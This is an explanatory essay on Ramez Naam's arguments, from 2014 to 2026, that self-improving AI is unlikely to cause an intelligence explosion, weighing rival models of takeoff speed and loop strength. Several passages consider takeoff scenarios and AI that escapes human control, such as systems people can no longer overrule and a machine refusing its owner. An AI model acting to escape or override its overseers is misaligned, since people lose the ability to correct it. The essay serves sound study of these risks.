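# Ramez Naam on why self-improving AI is unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion

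## Who is Ramez Naam, and what future does he expect?

Ramez Naam is an American computer scientist, science fiction writer and clean-energy investor. He expects artificial intelligence to improve faster than almost any earlier technology, but he doubts that it will suddenly leap far beyond human abilities by taking over the work of improving itself. Many people who build AI, and many who fear it, expect such a leap. Naam first argued against it in two guest posts in February 2014. He made a new case, based on data, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, which appeared on the economist Noah Smith’s blog in September 2026.

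Naam spent 13 years at Microsoft, where he led teams working on email, web browsing, search and artificial intelligence. Their products included Outlook, Internet Explorer and Bing, according to the Foresight Institute's short profile, *Ramez Naam*. He held almost 20 patents by the time he gave a Microsoft talk on his book *The Infinite Resource*. His first book, *More Than Human* (2005), surveyed gene therapy, neurotechnology and other ways of enhancing people, and won an award for contributions to transhumanism, the movement that favours such enhancement. In his later Nexus novels, a party drug made of nanotechnology gives its users telepathy. Naam has also co-chaired the energy and environment programme at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school named after the singularity, an event he doubts will happen. By the time of Increment's *Interview with Ramez Naam, futurist, author,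 and energy tech investor* (2018), he was investing in energy technology as well as writing about it.

### The idea he disputes

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in the mid-1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, Good reasoned, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It would build a better successor, the successor would build a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, took the thought further in a 1993 essay. Vinge's name for the break in history that would follow was the Singularity, and he expected it between 2005 and 2030, as Smith recalls in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). (Some later writers use the word more loosely, for the arrival of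 digital minds of any kind.)

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI building better AI, which is then better at building AI. An intelligence explosion is RSI in which each round of gains is larger or faster than the last. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or FOOM, is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, months or about a year. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

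Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can happen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI doing AI research produces a gain of 10 points on some scale, the improved AI then adds 5, the next version adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. AI improves itself in every round, but the total gain never passes 20 points. If each gain is instead 20% larger than the last, the total grows without limit. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating whole processes, faster progress, RSI and an explosion, and he warns against treating one as evidence of the next.

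Many people in AI safety expect these stages to follow one another quickly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes their view that AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years, and that the resulting loop will soon produce superintelligence. They expect superintelligence to transform the world shortly after it arrives, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade.

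Naam disputes the step from automated research to superintelligence, though he accepts much of what comes before it. His 2014 essays already accepted that machine minds are possible in principle, and he now says that AI is helping to improve itself and that superintelligence exists in narrow fields. But he argues that, on present evidence, even fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not run away. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

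Naam put his view less carefully in March 2026, when he dismissed the Singularity as "bad sci-fi" in the outline of a conference talk, *Two Hours of AI Optimism*. His September claim, which is the one worth testing, is narrower because it concerns what current data support and what is likely to happen soon.

### New ideas and finite resources

Naam thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely even though he is optimistic about technology. Smith, who has argued with him about this in private, counts him among the most wide-eyed techno-optimists. Naam explained his optimism in *The Infinite Resource* (2013) and, more briefly, in Scientific American's *The Limits of the Earth, Part 2*. He argues that knowledge is the most valuable resource because new ideas enlarge the usable stock of every other resource.

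Food is his longest-running example. A hunter-gatherer needed perhaps 3,000 acres to live on. Farming now feeds the average person from about a third of an acre, a roughly ten-thousandfold gain over ten thousand years. Seawater was useless for drinking or irrigation until people learned to remove the salt. Membranes that let water through but block salt have cut the energy needed to do this nearly tenfold since 1970. The sun delivers about 5,000 times as much energy as humanity uses, but people lack a cheap way to capture and store it.

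Naam argues that steady growth need not exhaust a finite stock of resources, because wealth can grow without material use growing too. Birth rates fall as incomes and education rise, so he expects population to level off at 9 or 10 billion. The average American used slightly less energy when he wrote than in the 1970s, although output per person had doubled. He concedes that this is partly because factories moved abroad, and that global carbon emissions were still rising.

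His optimism was also conditional. He wrote that it was "not at all clear" whether the world was on track to win the race between innovation and environmental damage. He wanted much more public money for clean-energy research, and a price on carbon, because each ton of carbon dioxide did between $55 and $250 of damage that the people burning fuel did not have to pay for. In his account, acid rain and ozone-destroying gases declined because governments restricted them, and markets then found cheap ways to comply.

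### The solar forecast

In March 2011, while researching the book, Naam applied this optimism to solar power in a guest post for Scientific American, *Smaller, cheaper, faster*. He plotted the price of solar modules (the panels without installation), which had fallen from $22 per watt in 1980 to under $3, an average of 7% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line, which means the price had fallen by a roughly constant percentage each year.

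Naam projected that if the trend continued, solar modules would cost just over 50 cents per watt in 20 years. Solar electricity would match the average American retail price of 12 cents per kilowatt hour in about 2020, and in 2030 it would probably cost half of what coal power cost in 2011. He warned that processes that look exponential eventually level off.

The module forecast proved far too cautious. In a later update to *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?*, Naam (2011) noted that modules had reached 50 cents per watt by April 2015, about 15 years early. He also listed his mistakes. He had assumed that the cost of whole systems would fall as fast as the cost of panels, but it fell more slowly. He had left out storage, and he had compared solar with the retail price of electricity, although a power plant has to compete with the wholesale price, then 6 to 7 cents.

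Naam's projection for electricity looks better against later figures than that list suggests. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a study for the International Renewable Energy Agency, puts the average cost of power from new large solar plants at $408 per megawatt hour in 2010, $61 in 2020 and $44 in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. The 2020 figure equals 6.1 cents per kilowatt hour, about half of what Naam had projected for that year. The comparison is rough, because the study gives a world average for large plants and Naam's figure was for the United States. The cost of large batteries, which he had left out, has fallen by about 95% since 2010.

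The average cost of new solar power then levelled off, at $43 in 2023 and 2024 and $44 in 2025. Dardour and colleagues attribute the 2025 rise to financing costs in China, and expect costs to fall until 2035, but less steeply than before. So the 2011 warning has held up as well as the forecast. One good forecast about solar power is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that Naam's doubts about an intelligence explosion don't come from a failure to take exponential curves seriously.

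### What a learning curve costs

Naam plotted solar prices against time. Many researchers prefer to plot prices against the total amount of a product ever made. The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that each doubling of this total lowers the price by about the same percentage. Solar panels follow Wright's law closely. Their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019.

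If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%, one doubling leaves 80% of the original cost, two leave 64%, and *n* doublings leave 0.8 to the power *n*. Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024 and reduce the cost to about 10.7% of the original.

If the first panel counts as one unit, the world has made 1,024 units after ten doublings. The eleventh doubling requires another 1,024, as many as in all of history so far, to cut the price by another 20%. If yearly production stayed constant, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and the price would fall more and more slowly. The price falls steadily from year to year only while production grows exponentially. A learning curve is thus a clear case of what economists call diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort brings a smaller gain than the last.

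It is also a feedback loop. Cheaper panels attract new buyers, and filling their orders gives manufacturers practice that makes panels cheaper still. There is decent evidence that practice causes the savings. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War, when orders were driven by the war and not by low prices. Our World in Data reports their finding that prices fell faster as production surged and more slowly once demand shrank. Yet over four decades, this loop produced a fairly regular decline in panel prices and no runaway. A process can reinforce itself and still need more and more outside input to keep improving at the same rate.

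Naam sees AI in much the same way as solar power. He treats intelligence as growing roughly with the logarithm of compute, the amount of computation behind a model, so each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The analogy is weakened by the fact that AI can do AI research, whereas solar panels do not design better solar panels. People who expect an intelligence explosion will say that this difference is decisive. Learning curves show that self-reinforcement alone is not enough to cause runaway growth, but they don't show how strong the reinforcement is when the product can itself do research.

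### AI in many hands

Naam gives his fullest picture of the AI industry in the March talk, where he describes close competition rather than one laboratory or machine pulling away from everyone else. The lead in the public rankings changed hands five times in four weeks in late 2025. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months, down from 20 months. Naam expects models of frontier quality to fit on a thumb drive within ten years, and concludes that nobody can contain AI. He also speaks of a thousandfold fall in the cost of frontier models in a year, which makes sense only for a fixed level of ability, since the newest models have not become a thousand times cheaper.

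Naam argues that if anyone can download a capable model and strip out its safeguards, making one company's model safe doesn't protect people from the others. He concludes that safety has to come from a wider system of detection, prevention and response, in which defenders also use AI. His slogan is that the only thing that stops "a bad guy with an AI" is a good guy with one. In another talk, *Everything You've Heard About AI is Wrong*, he sees neither an AI utopia nor an AI dystopia coming and asks society to become more resilient and adaptable.

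Naam's argument about competition is separate from his argument about diminishing returns, though listeners could easily confuse the two. Close competition makes it less likely that a single firm will end up in sole control, but it doesn't make an intelligence explosion less likely. If self-improvement became explosive past some threshold, several firms might cross it within months of each other. A three-month lag is short only while progress is gradual. In a takeoff lasting days or weeks, a firm three months behind would be too far behind to matter, and so would the defenders. Naam's safety plan therefore depends on his claim that no such takeoff is coming.

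### Does the explosion matter?

The main objection to Naam's argument holds even if that claim is true. In November 2026 Smith observed that almost every conversation he hears about AI safety is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow or pause AI to prevent an explosion. He had come to doubt that this was the right discussion. He still thought the danger was real. Two months earlier, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he had wanted both AI sceptics and China to become properly scared.

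Smith had already given his reason in the preface to Naam's September post. He wrote that AI is now superhuman in many respects. At the current pace, he said, it will soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them, and "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike," with or without an intelligence explosion.

Naam's argument against an intelligence explosion concerns how fast AI will improve, and it sets no limit on how capable AI can become. His own optimism gives reason to expect large gains even without an explosion. The price of a solar panel fell by 99.6% without any runaway in solar power. If AI keeps up what he calls incredibly rapid progress, the dangers that depend on how capable it is, such as engineered diseases or systems that people can no longer overrule, will still arrive, only later.

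The speed of AI progress still matters, though. If an intelligence explosion is likely, people may get no second chance after the first serious failure, which makes pausing beforehand far more attractive. If Naam is right that progress will be gradual, they will have time to watch systems fail at a modest level of ability, repair them, and write rules before the stakes rise.

His proposals make reasonable use of it against one danger, misuse. Many attackers with downloaded models will face many defenders with slightly better ones. That may be enough in computer security, where defenders can find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. It is less reassuring where attack is inherently easier than defence, as with a new virus, because a better model can't cure people overnight.

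The proposals help much less if the AI itself goes wrong. A good guy with an AI can help only if the AI does what he wants, and Naam knows that this is difficult. He cites Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a case where heavy-handed control produced ugly side effects. He also remarks that every major model, including Grok and China's DeepSeek, has much the same political leanings because they all learned from similar text. This is a problem for a defence that relies on variety, because rival companies' models may have the same hidden faults, and an AI that is supposed to catch a failure could share it.

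The safety part of the March outline also includes nothing like the carbon price. On climate, Naam argued that ingenuity would go in the right direction only once governments made polluters pay for the damage. AI companies can impose risks on people who never bought their products, and so far he has not said who should make them pay.

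## Why did he argue in 2014 that self-improving AI would level off?

In 2014 Naam wrote two guest posts for the blog of Charlie Stross, a British science fiction writer. The first, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, called Vinge's picture of a hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong" and added that companies had little reason to build strong AI. The second, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, gave the mathematics. Naam later corrected the first post's central example in an updated, undated version on his own site.

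Naam was responding to Vinge's claim that each AI would build a smarter successor in less time than its own creation had taken, until a generation lasted less than a second. He replied that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. He gave the example of chemistry, where people have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, but the work is still hard. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. That is hopeless for more than a few electrons, so chemists approximate. Even the fastest and crudest approximations take time proportional to the square of the system's size, so a molecule twice as big takes four times as long.

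### The N-squared model

Naam asked readers to suppose that designing intelligence is an N² problem too. Intelligence here means the ability to do AI research, so a mind at level 2 does twice as much research as a mind at level 1, but it takes four times as much work to design.

If a human team with a combined ability of 1 builds an AI with an ability of 2, the AI can do twice as much work as the team did, given the same time and equipment. Because difficulty rises with the square of the ability level, twice the work multiplies ability by only √2, so the AI's successor reaches 2.83, a gain of 41%. The successor can do 1.41 times as much work as its maker did, which multiplies ability by √1.41, a gain of 19%. The next two gains are 9% and 4%.

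Each improvement factor is the square root of the one before. Their product is 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), which equals 2 because the exponents add up to 1. No later generation will be more than twice as capable as the first AI, or four times as capable as the human team.

The same reasoning applies if the work needed to reach level I grows as I^k. Each improvement factor is then the previous one raised to the power 1/k. For any k above 1, the gains after the first AI together approach a factor of 2^(1/(k−1)).

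The first version of Naam's post said the AI could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself." Naam had divided by √2 when he should have multiplied, and the error came to light in the comments under the post. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who quotes the original wording at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objected that the result made no sense, since an AI can always match itself by making a copy. That objection is right, but it applies only to the first version. In the corrected version, the gains still shrink from one generation to the next, which is all Naam needed for his argument.

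Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, graphed several degrees of difficulty in a spreadsheet. Naam concluded from the graph that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. He thought it quite possible that the true difficulty was exponential, which grows faster than any fixed power. The graph included hardware that the AI might design for itself, but not the general improvement of hardware over the years.

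"Almost any" is too strong. The first AI's line improves fourfold before it stalls if k is 1.5, but 1,024-fold if k is 1.1, and a ceiling that high would not be reassuring. Naam allowed for this when he wrote that a takeoff needs difficulty that is linear or very close to it. But his argument then depends on how far k lies above 1, and in 2014 he had no measurement of it. Chemistry can't supply one, because N in a chemical simulation is the number of particles, which doesn't measure how hard it is to design a mind.

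### If research accumulates

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that each generation must do all the work of designing its successor with the same fixed amount of time and equipment. Real researchers keep what their predecessors found and continue the work. The next calculation, which is not Naam's, keeps his rule about difficulty but drops the fixed limit on time and equipment.

Let it take I^k units of research in total to reach level I, and let an AI at level I produce I units of research per unit of time. The stock of research then grows at the rate I. Raising the level by a small amount dI costs k × I^(k−1) × dI units, so the level itself rises at the rate

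dI/dt = I^(2−k) / k.

In Naam's own case, k = 2, the right-hand side is 1/2, so intelligence rises at a steady rate without ever reaching a ceiling. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

| Difficulty (k) | Total gain after the first AI, with fixed effort per generation | Growth if research accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit, and each gain is larger than the last | Faster than exponential |
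| 1 | No limit, doubling every generation | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 1,024 times | In step with the tenth power of time |
| 1.5 | 4 times | In step with the square of time |
| 2 | 2 times | Linear |
| 3 | 1.41 times | In step with the square root of time |

So Naam was right that the loop doesn't run away when k is above 1, but wrong that it must level off. *Why AI may not foom*, an online essay, also puts the threshold at k = 1, since an AI's software keeps doubling at regular intervals only if each doubling takes about twice as much effort as the last. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess as its model of diminishing returns. It assumed that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which gives growth slightly faster than linear, again with no ceiling.

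Gwern's best objection is that an AI could acquire more computation. Naam's model estimates how much intelligence a fixed amount of computation can produce, but one can as easily estimate how much computation the next doubling of intelligence requires, and then obtain it. Humanity did something similar when it took control of a large share of the biosphere's energy, and companies such as Google already run millions of processor cores.

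Suppose that a more capable AI earns or builds more computing power, so that the number of copies at work rises in proportion to I. Research output then grows as I², the growth rate becomes I^(3−k)/k, and the threshold moves from k = 1 to k = 2. Naam's example, which levelled off in his version and rose in a straight line in the previous one, now grows exponentially, and any slightly easier problem produces runaway growth. The outcome also depends on how quickly capability turns into more chips, power stations and laboratories, which take time to build.

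### How long a generation takes

Naam's model counts generations but doesn't specify how long each one lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord made time central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). Recent models of self-improvement mostly use equations like the one above, in which growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that the result changes when AI improves in steps, as it does in practice, because someone has to train a new model before it can help with the next.

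If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot reach infinity by then, however fast the improvements grow. It can do so only if the steps shorten quickly enough for their total time to be finite. Steps lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shorten fast enough, because their sum has no limit. If each step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite period, and even a small fixed gain per step is enough to reach infinity. Ord illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which computers design faster computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

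Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, then grow exponentially at a faster rate set by the pace of the machines, and finally level off.

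This is good support for Naam against Vinge, whose argument required AI generations to shorten to a fraction of a second, but much weaker support for Naam's practical conclusion. Ord warns that if self-improvement just made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even though the shape of the curve would be the same.

The novelist William Hertling replied to Naam within weeks and agreed that there would be no hard takeoff, because testing would slow self-improvement. In his example, an AI needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training and two hours of tests, trying them one at a time takes 1.4 years. But Hertling assumed that the AI had no spare computers for testing ideas in parallel. With ten times as many machines, it could try them all in seven weeks.

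### Intel and other corporations

In an example from outside mathematics, Naam wrote that superhuman intelligences already exist and already work on improving themselves, and that "we call them corporations." Intel combined tens of thousands of human minds with what he guessed were millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors ran better design software, which helped with the next generation. This loop drove Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, but each doubling still took about the same time.

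A constant doubling time is exponential growth, so Intel's example is evidence against both a runaway and levelling off. It fits the N² model badly unless something else was also growing, and the industry was spending ever more money and employing ever more people to keep Moore's law going. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that belief in an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. A *Summary* of the paper cites an estimate that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

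The best reply to the analogy is that faster chips helped Intel's engineers but did not produce more engineers or cleverer ones, so the most important part of the feedback loop was missing. An AI that could do the engineers' work would supply that part, because each improvement would also improve the researchers, and anyone with enough computers could run more of them. Intel's tools improved while its problems got harder and its supply of talent grew slowly, so its record can't show what happens when the technology itself provides the talent.

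Naam's partial answer was that the first AI smarter than a person would not be smarter than all the people who had made it possible combined, including those behind its chips, metals and manufacturing equipment. He estimated that there were at least tens of thousands of them, and joked that such an AI might get good job offers from one of the organisations involved.

Hertling accepted this about the first AI but denied that it would hold for long. The best chess program runs on millions of ordinary computers, whereas the world has perhaps a few thousand very strong human players. If Moore's law continued, an AI that needed 10,000 computers would need 100 ten years later and only one ten years after that. Hertling called this growth from one machine mind to a civilisation of them in about twenty years a soft takeoff. He thought that even a takeoff this gradual would probably leave the future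 out of human control.

### Hard problems and good approximations

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a later debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, Naam again argued that the difficulty of the problems would limit self-improving AI. He said that exponentially more computing power yields roughly linear progress on NP-hard problems, a large class for which nobody knows a fast exact method. He also cited "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelt backwards), which describes how drug development has slowed while computers have sped up.

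Gwern replies that such results apply to exact solutions in the worst case, and practical work rarely needs an exact solution or has to handle the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is a textbook NP-hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

Protein folding was one of Naam's own examples of a problem that had resisted computers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the folded shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It did this by learning from many thousands of structures that biologists had already worked out, not by solving the Schrödinger equation. Decades of slow progress on a hard calculation were a poor guide to how soon somebody would find another method.

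The example doesn't refute Naam completely. AlphaFold 2 depended on a huge stock of expensive measurements, and predicting a shape is much easier than predicting what a drug will do inside a body, which Naam had also listed. He knew that chemists approximate, and he warned that an approximate answer may be wrong, which is a problem for an AI that is redesigning itself. An AI could test each design before adopting it, but that would take the time that Hertling had counted.

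### How much improvement would be enough?

Gwern also accuses Naam of attacking a straw man. Naam had said that the shrinking gains he described were "not escape velocity," but neither Good nor Vinge needed improvement to go on forever. Gwern writes that a runaway train only has to escape its operators, not accelerate to the speed of light. Dvorsky made the same point in the debate. Naam wanted to keep "singularity" for values that go to infinity, and Dvorsky replied that nobody expected infinity, only a very high value reached fairly quickly.

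Gwern adds that a modest lead can be decisive. On 2016 ratings, the best chess program would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Similarly, humans took over the planet even though extra neurons brought diminishing returns throughout. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat but is not obviously 113 times as clever.

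These are good reasons to think that an AI two or four times as capable as its makers could be dangerous, but not that it would arrive suddenly. Gwern reconstructs the argument from complexity as concluding that AI will have only small long-term consequences, but Naam never drew that conclusion. In his first post, he wrote that digital minds with human-level reasoning would be "a pretty tremendous thing." He and Gwern disagree less about the mathematics than about which outcome to worry about.

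### Who would want to build it?

Naam also argued in 2014 that hardly anyone was working on strong AI, because hardly anyone had a reason to. Nobody knew how to build a sentient machine, he wrote, and the research might take decades of unlimited spending. Customers would not want one, since a car with opinions might refuse to drive them somewhere or ask for a raise. No investor would want to deal with the question of whether a sentient machine's owner could switch it off.

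He was equally doubtful about creating a digital mind by uploading a human one, although he thought it was possible in principle and expected supercomputers to be able to simulate a whole brain in real time by about 2035 to 2040. The only scanning methods that captured enough detail destroyed the brain, and simulations at the time left out much that might matter, such as the receptors that drugs act on and the glial cells that surround neurons.

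Almost all of this concerns sentience, the capacity to feel and to have a will of one's own, while the summary at the top of the post uses the term "strong AI." An AI could be very capable without being sentient. Naam predicted heavy demand for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions and deal with other people on its owner's behalf, and he thought it could be "all artifice." This describes the assistants that companies now sell well. But a system of that kind, if it is good enough, can also do AI research. That takes skill, and whether the system feels anything makes no difference to the self-improvement loop. Dvorsky told Naam that narrow but powerful AI would be enough and that sentience was irrelevant.

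Hertling disputed the claim about incentives, pointing to the billions going into AI and brain research and to lonely old people who might welcome a machine companion. He also argued that a customer-service agent needs goals and the motivation to meet them, which he called something like sentience. Like Naam, he confused having goals with being sentient, since a program can pursue a goal whether or not it feels anything.

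The incentives claim has failed as a forecast about capability. The preface to Naam's September 2026 essay reproduces a post in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, is reported as saying that AI able to do AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell. Naam no longer relies on a lack of interest, and his 2026 estimate of the strength of the self-improvement loop concerns what happens when laboratories try to build self-improving AI.

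The debate with Dvorsky already contained a reason to expect that they would. Dvorsky predicted that a huge commercial market and an arms race between military powers would both reward ever more powerful AI. Naam agreed about the arms race. He said the first country to deploy drones that need no pilot will have an edge on the battlefield, because human reflexes are slow and radio links are easy to jam.

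## Why does he think today's self-improvement loop is too weak?

In 2014 Naam could only guess how fast AI research gets harder as AI improves, but in his September 2026 essay he estimated it. He argues that even if AI did all the research itself, its self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Loop strength is the amount of further improvement that a given improvement causes through AI's own research. At a strength of 1, the loop just sustains itself, so Naam's estimate amounts to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose better software improves AI by 10 points. At a strength of 0.1, the improved AI adds 1 point, then 0.1, and the total settles at about 11. At 0.2, it settles at 12.5. At 1, every round adds another 10 points.

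According to Smith, Naam thinks today's self-improvement loop is too weak because AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, and faster progress takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also sees no acceleration in AI progress so far, though others dispute this.

### How to measure the loop

The chart of loop strength in Naam's essay links to a model by nine economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, obtain loop strength by multiplying three numbers:

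- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows, in effect, when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Because the model multiplies them, one very small number makes the loop weak.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples about once a year, meaning that new methods reach the same ability with a third of the training compute. They also assume that research effort (people and the computers they use) has roughly tripled each year. On these assumptions, efficiency has grown as fast as effort, so they set the first number at 1.

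They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. The loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report.

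That puts loop strength at about 0.6. Naam and the economists agree that the loop is below the threshold but disagree about how far below. By the economists' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold, and they think it is getting stronger.

| Loop strength | A first gain of 10 adds up to | Research effort after algorithmic efficiency doubles | Time to the next doubling, compared with the last |
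|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.07 times | 1.87 times |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 1.15 times | 1.74 times |
| 0.6 | 25 | 1.52 times | 1.32 times |
| 1 | No limit | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | No limit, and each gain is larger than the last | 2.30 times | 0.87 times |

The last column assumes that the number of people and chips stays fixed, that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, and that doubling the effort halves the time. Under those conditions, progress slows at any strength below 1. In practice, companies keep adding chips and people, so AI can improve quickly, and accelerate for a while, even if the loop could not sustain itself.

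### The inputs that move the answer

The choice of estimate for the pace of algorithmic progress is enough to reverse the conclusion. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole training process. If their other inputs stay the same, the lowest estimate gives a loop strength of about 0.2, the top of Naam's range, and the highest gives about 1.2, past the threshold. These two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, though, because the low one covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge stock of text.

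Research effort may also have grown faster than the economists assume. They quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort were growing ninefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the return to research would be half as large, and loop strength would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, closer to Naam's figure.

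The economists find it hardest to measure how much a more capable AI adds to research. Besides asking engineers, they suggest estimating this from budgets. A company that spends well will spend more on AI the more it contributes to research, so AI's share of the research budget indicates how much the results depend on it. The economists combine this share with older estimates of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of a weaker one. With their other inputs, loop strength comes to roughly one to two times AI's share of the budget.

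A company that spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers would have a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the same as Naam's range. If the share rose to half, the strength would be 0.5 to 1. Naam may have used different inputs, but this is one way to get a figure as low as his from the model. The weakness of any such figure is that the share is low while people still do most of the work, but Naam's conclusion is about AI that does all of it.

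### How much research AI can do

Naam's evidence on how much research AI can do comes mostly from OpenAI. Three weeks before his essay, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern." It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

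Naam was more struck by the gap between activity and results. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), his October follow-up, he points out that OpenAI's use of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) had grown 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. If each doubling of token use brought the same percentage increase in experiments, that increase was only about 7%.

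This probably understates AI's contribution. Experiments need chips, so a researcher with ten times as many ideas can't run ten times as many experiments on the same machines. AI may also help people choose better experiments, which a simple count doesn't measure. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its activity figures, but also reported a widespread impression among staff that the tools were meaningfully speeding up research.

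In November Naam turned to a more direct measure, the length of the tasks AI models can complete, counted in human working time. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, rates models this way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of this length with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. Converting ECI scores to METR's scale implied that the best models on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which were therefore about 12 and 9 minutes.

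The twelve-minute figure is compatible with an intern that can do several days' work, because a system that manages some long tasks may reach 80% reliability only on very short ones. In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could distort the result badly. If nobody can do a quarter of the tasks at every length, no model will ever score 80%. Naam also complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so his comparison can't show whether Anthropic is ahead.

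Even an accurate figure for task length wouldn't measure how strong the loop is, because an AI that needs human help every 12 minutes may still let the person helping it work several times faster.

### Why further progress costs more

Naam thinks the loop is weak partly because intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute. In his March talk, he applied this to pretraining, to later training by trial and error, and to letting a model think longer before it answers. The evidence on training supports him. Cunningham and colleagues report that capability scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude.

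But his figure for the growth of training compute, a tripling every 18 months or about 2.1-fold a year, looks too low. The economists cite an estimate of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which includes little data after 2024. If that estimate is right, companies have been using more compute for each point of progress than Naam supposed, which helps his case.

But the logarithm alone doesn't make the loop weak. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds only 15 points, but the economists estimate that each point multiplies research productivity by about 1.09. Fifteen points therefore raise research productivity nearly fourfold, while a self-sustaining loop would need a tenfold rise. Gains that look linear on a capability index can still have a compounding effect on research, and the scaling curve doesn't measure the size of that effect.

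Research also gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries. Economists have found that farming, semiconductors and other industries need ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. Researchers studying software and AI algorithms find the same if they leave out AI's own contribution to the research. These measurements support Naam's argument much better than the comparison with chemistry behind his 2014 model does.

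Naam cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If every discovery is harder than the last, AI may have to contribute more and more just to prevent a slowdown. Its growing role in building AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress will speed up, and a steady pace doesn't show that AI is contributing little.

In March Naam expected money to become a limit too. The largest data-centre companies were investing about $650 billion a year in AI, which took 60 to 90% of their free cash flow, while their AI revenue was only about a tenth of that spending. He thought they might double their spending once more before losses or debt forced them to pull back. Energy was a small part of the cost, but a new data centre could wait five to seven years to connect to the grid.

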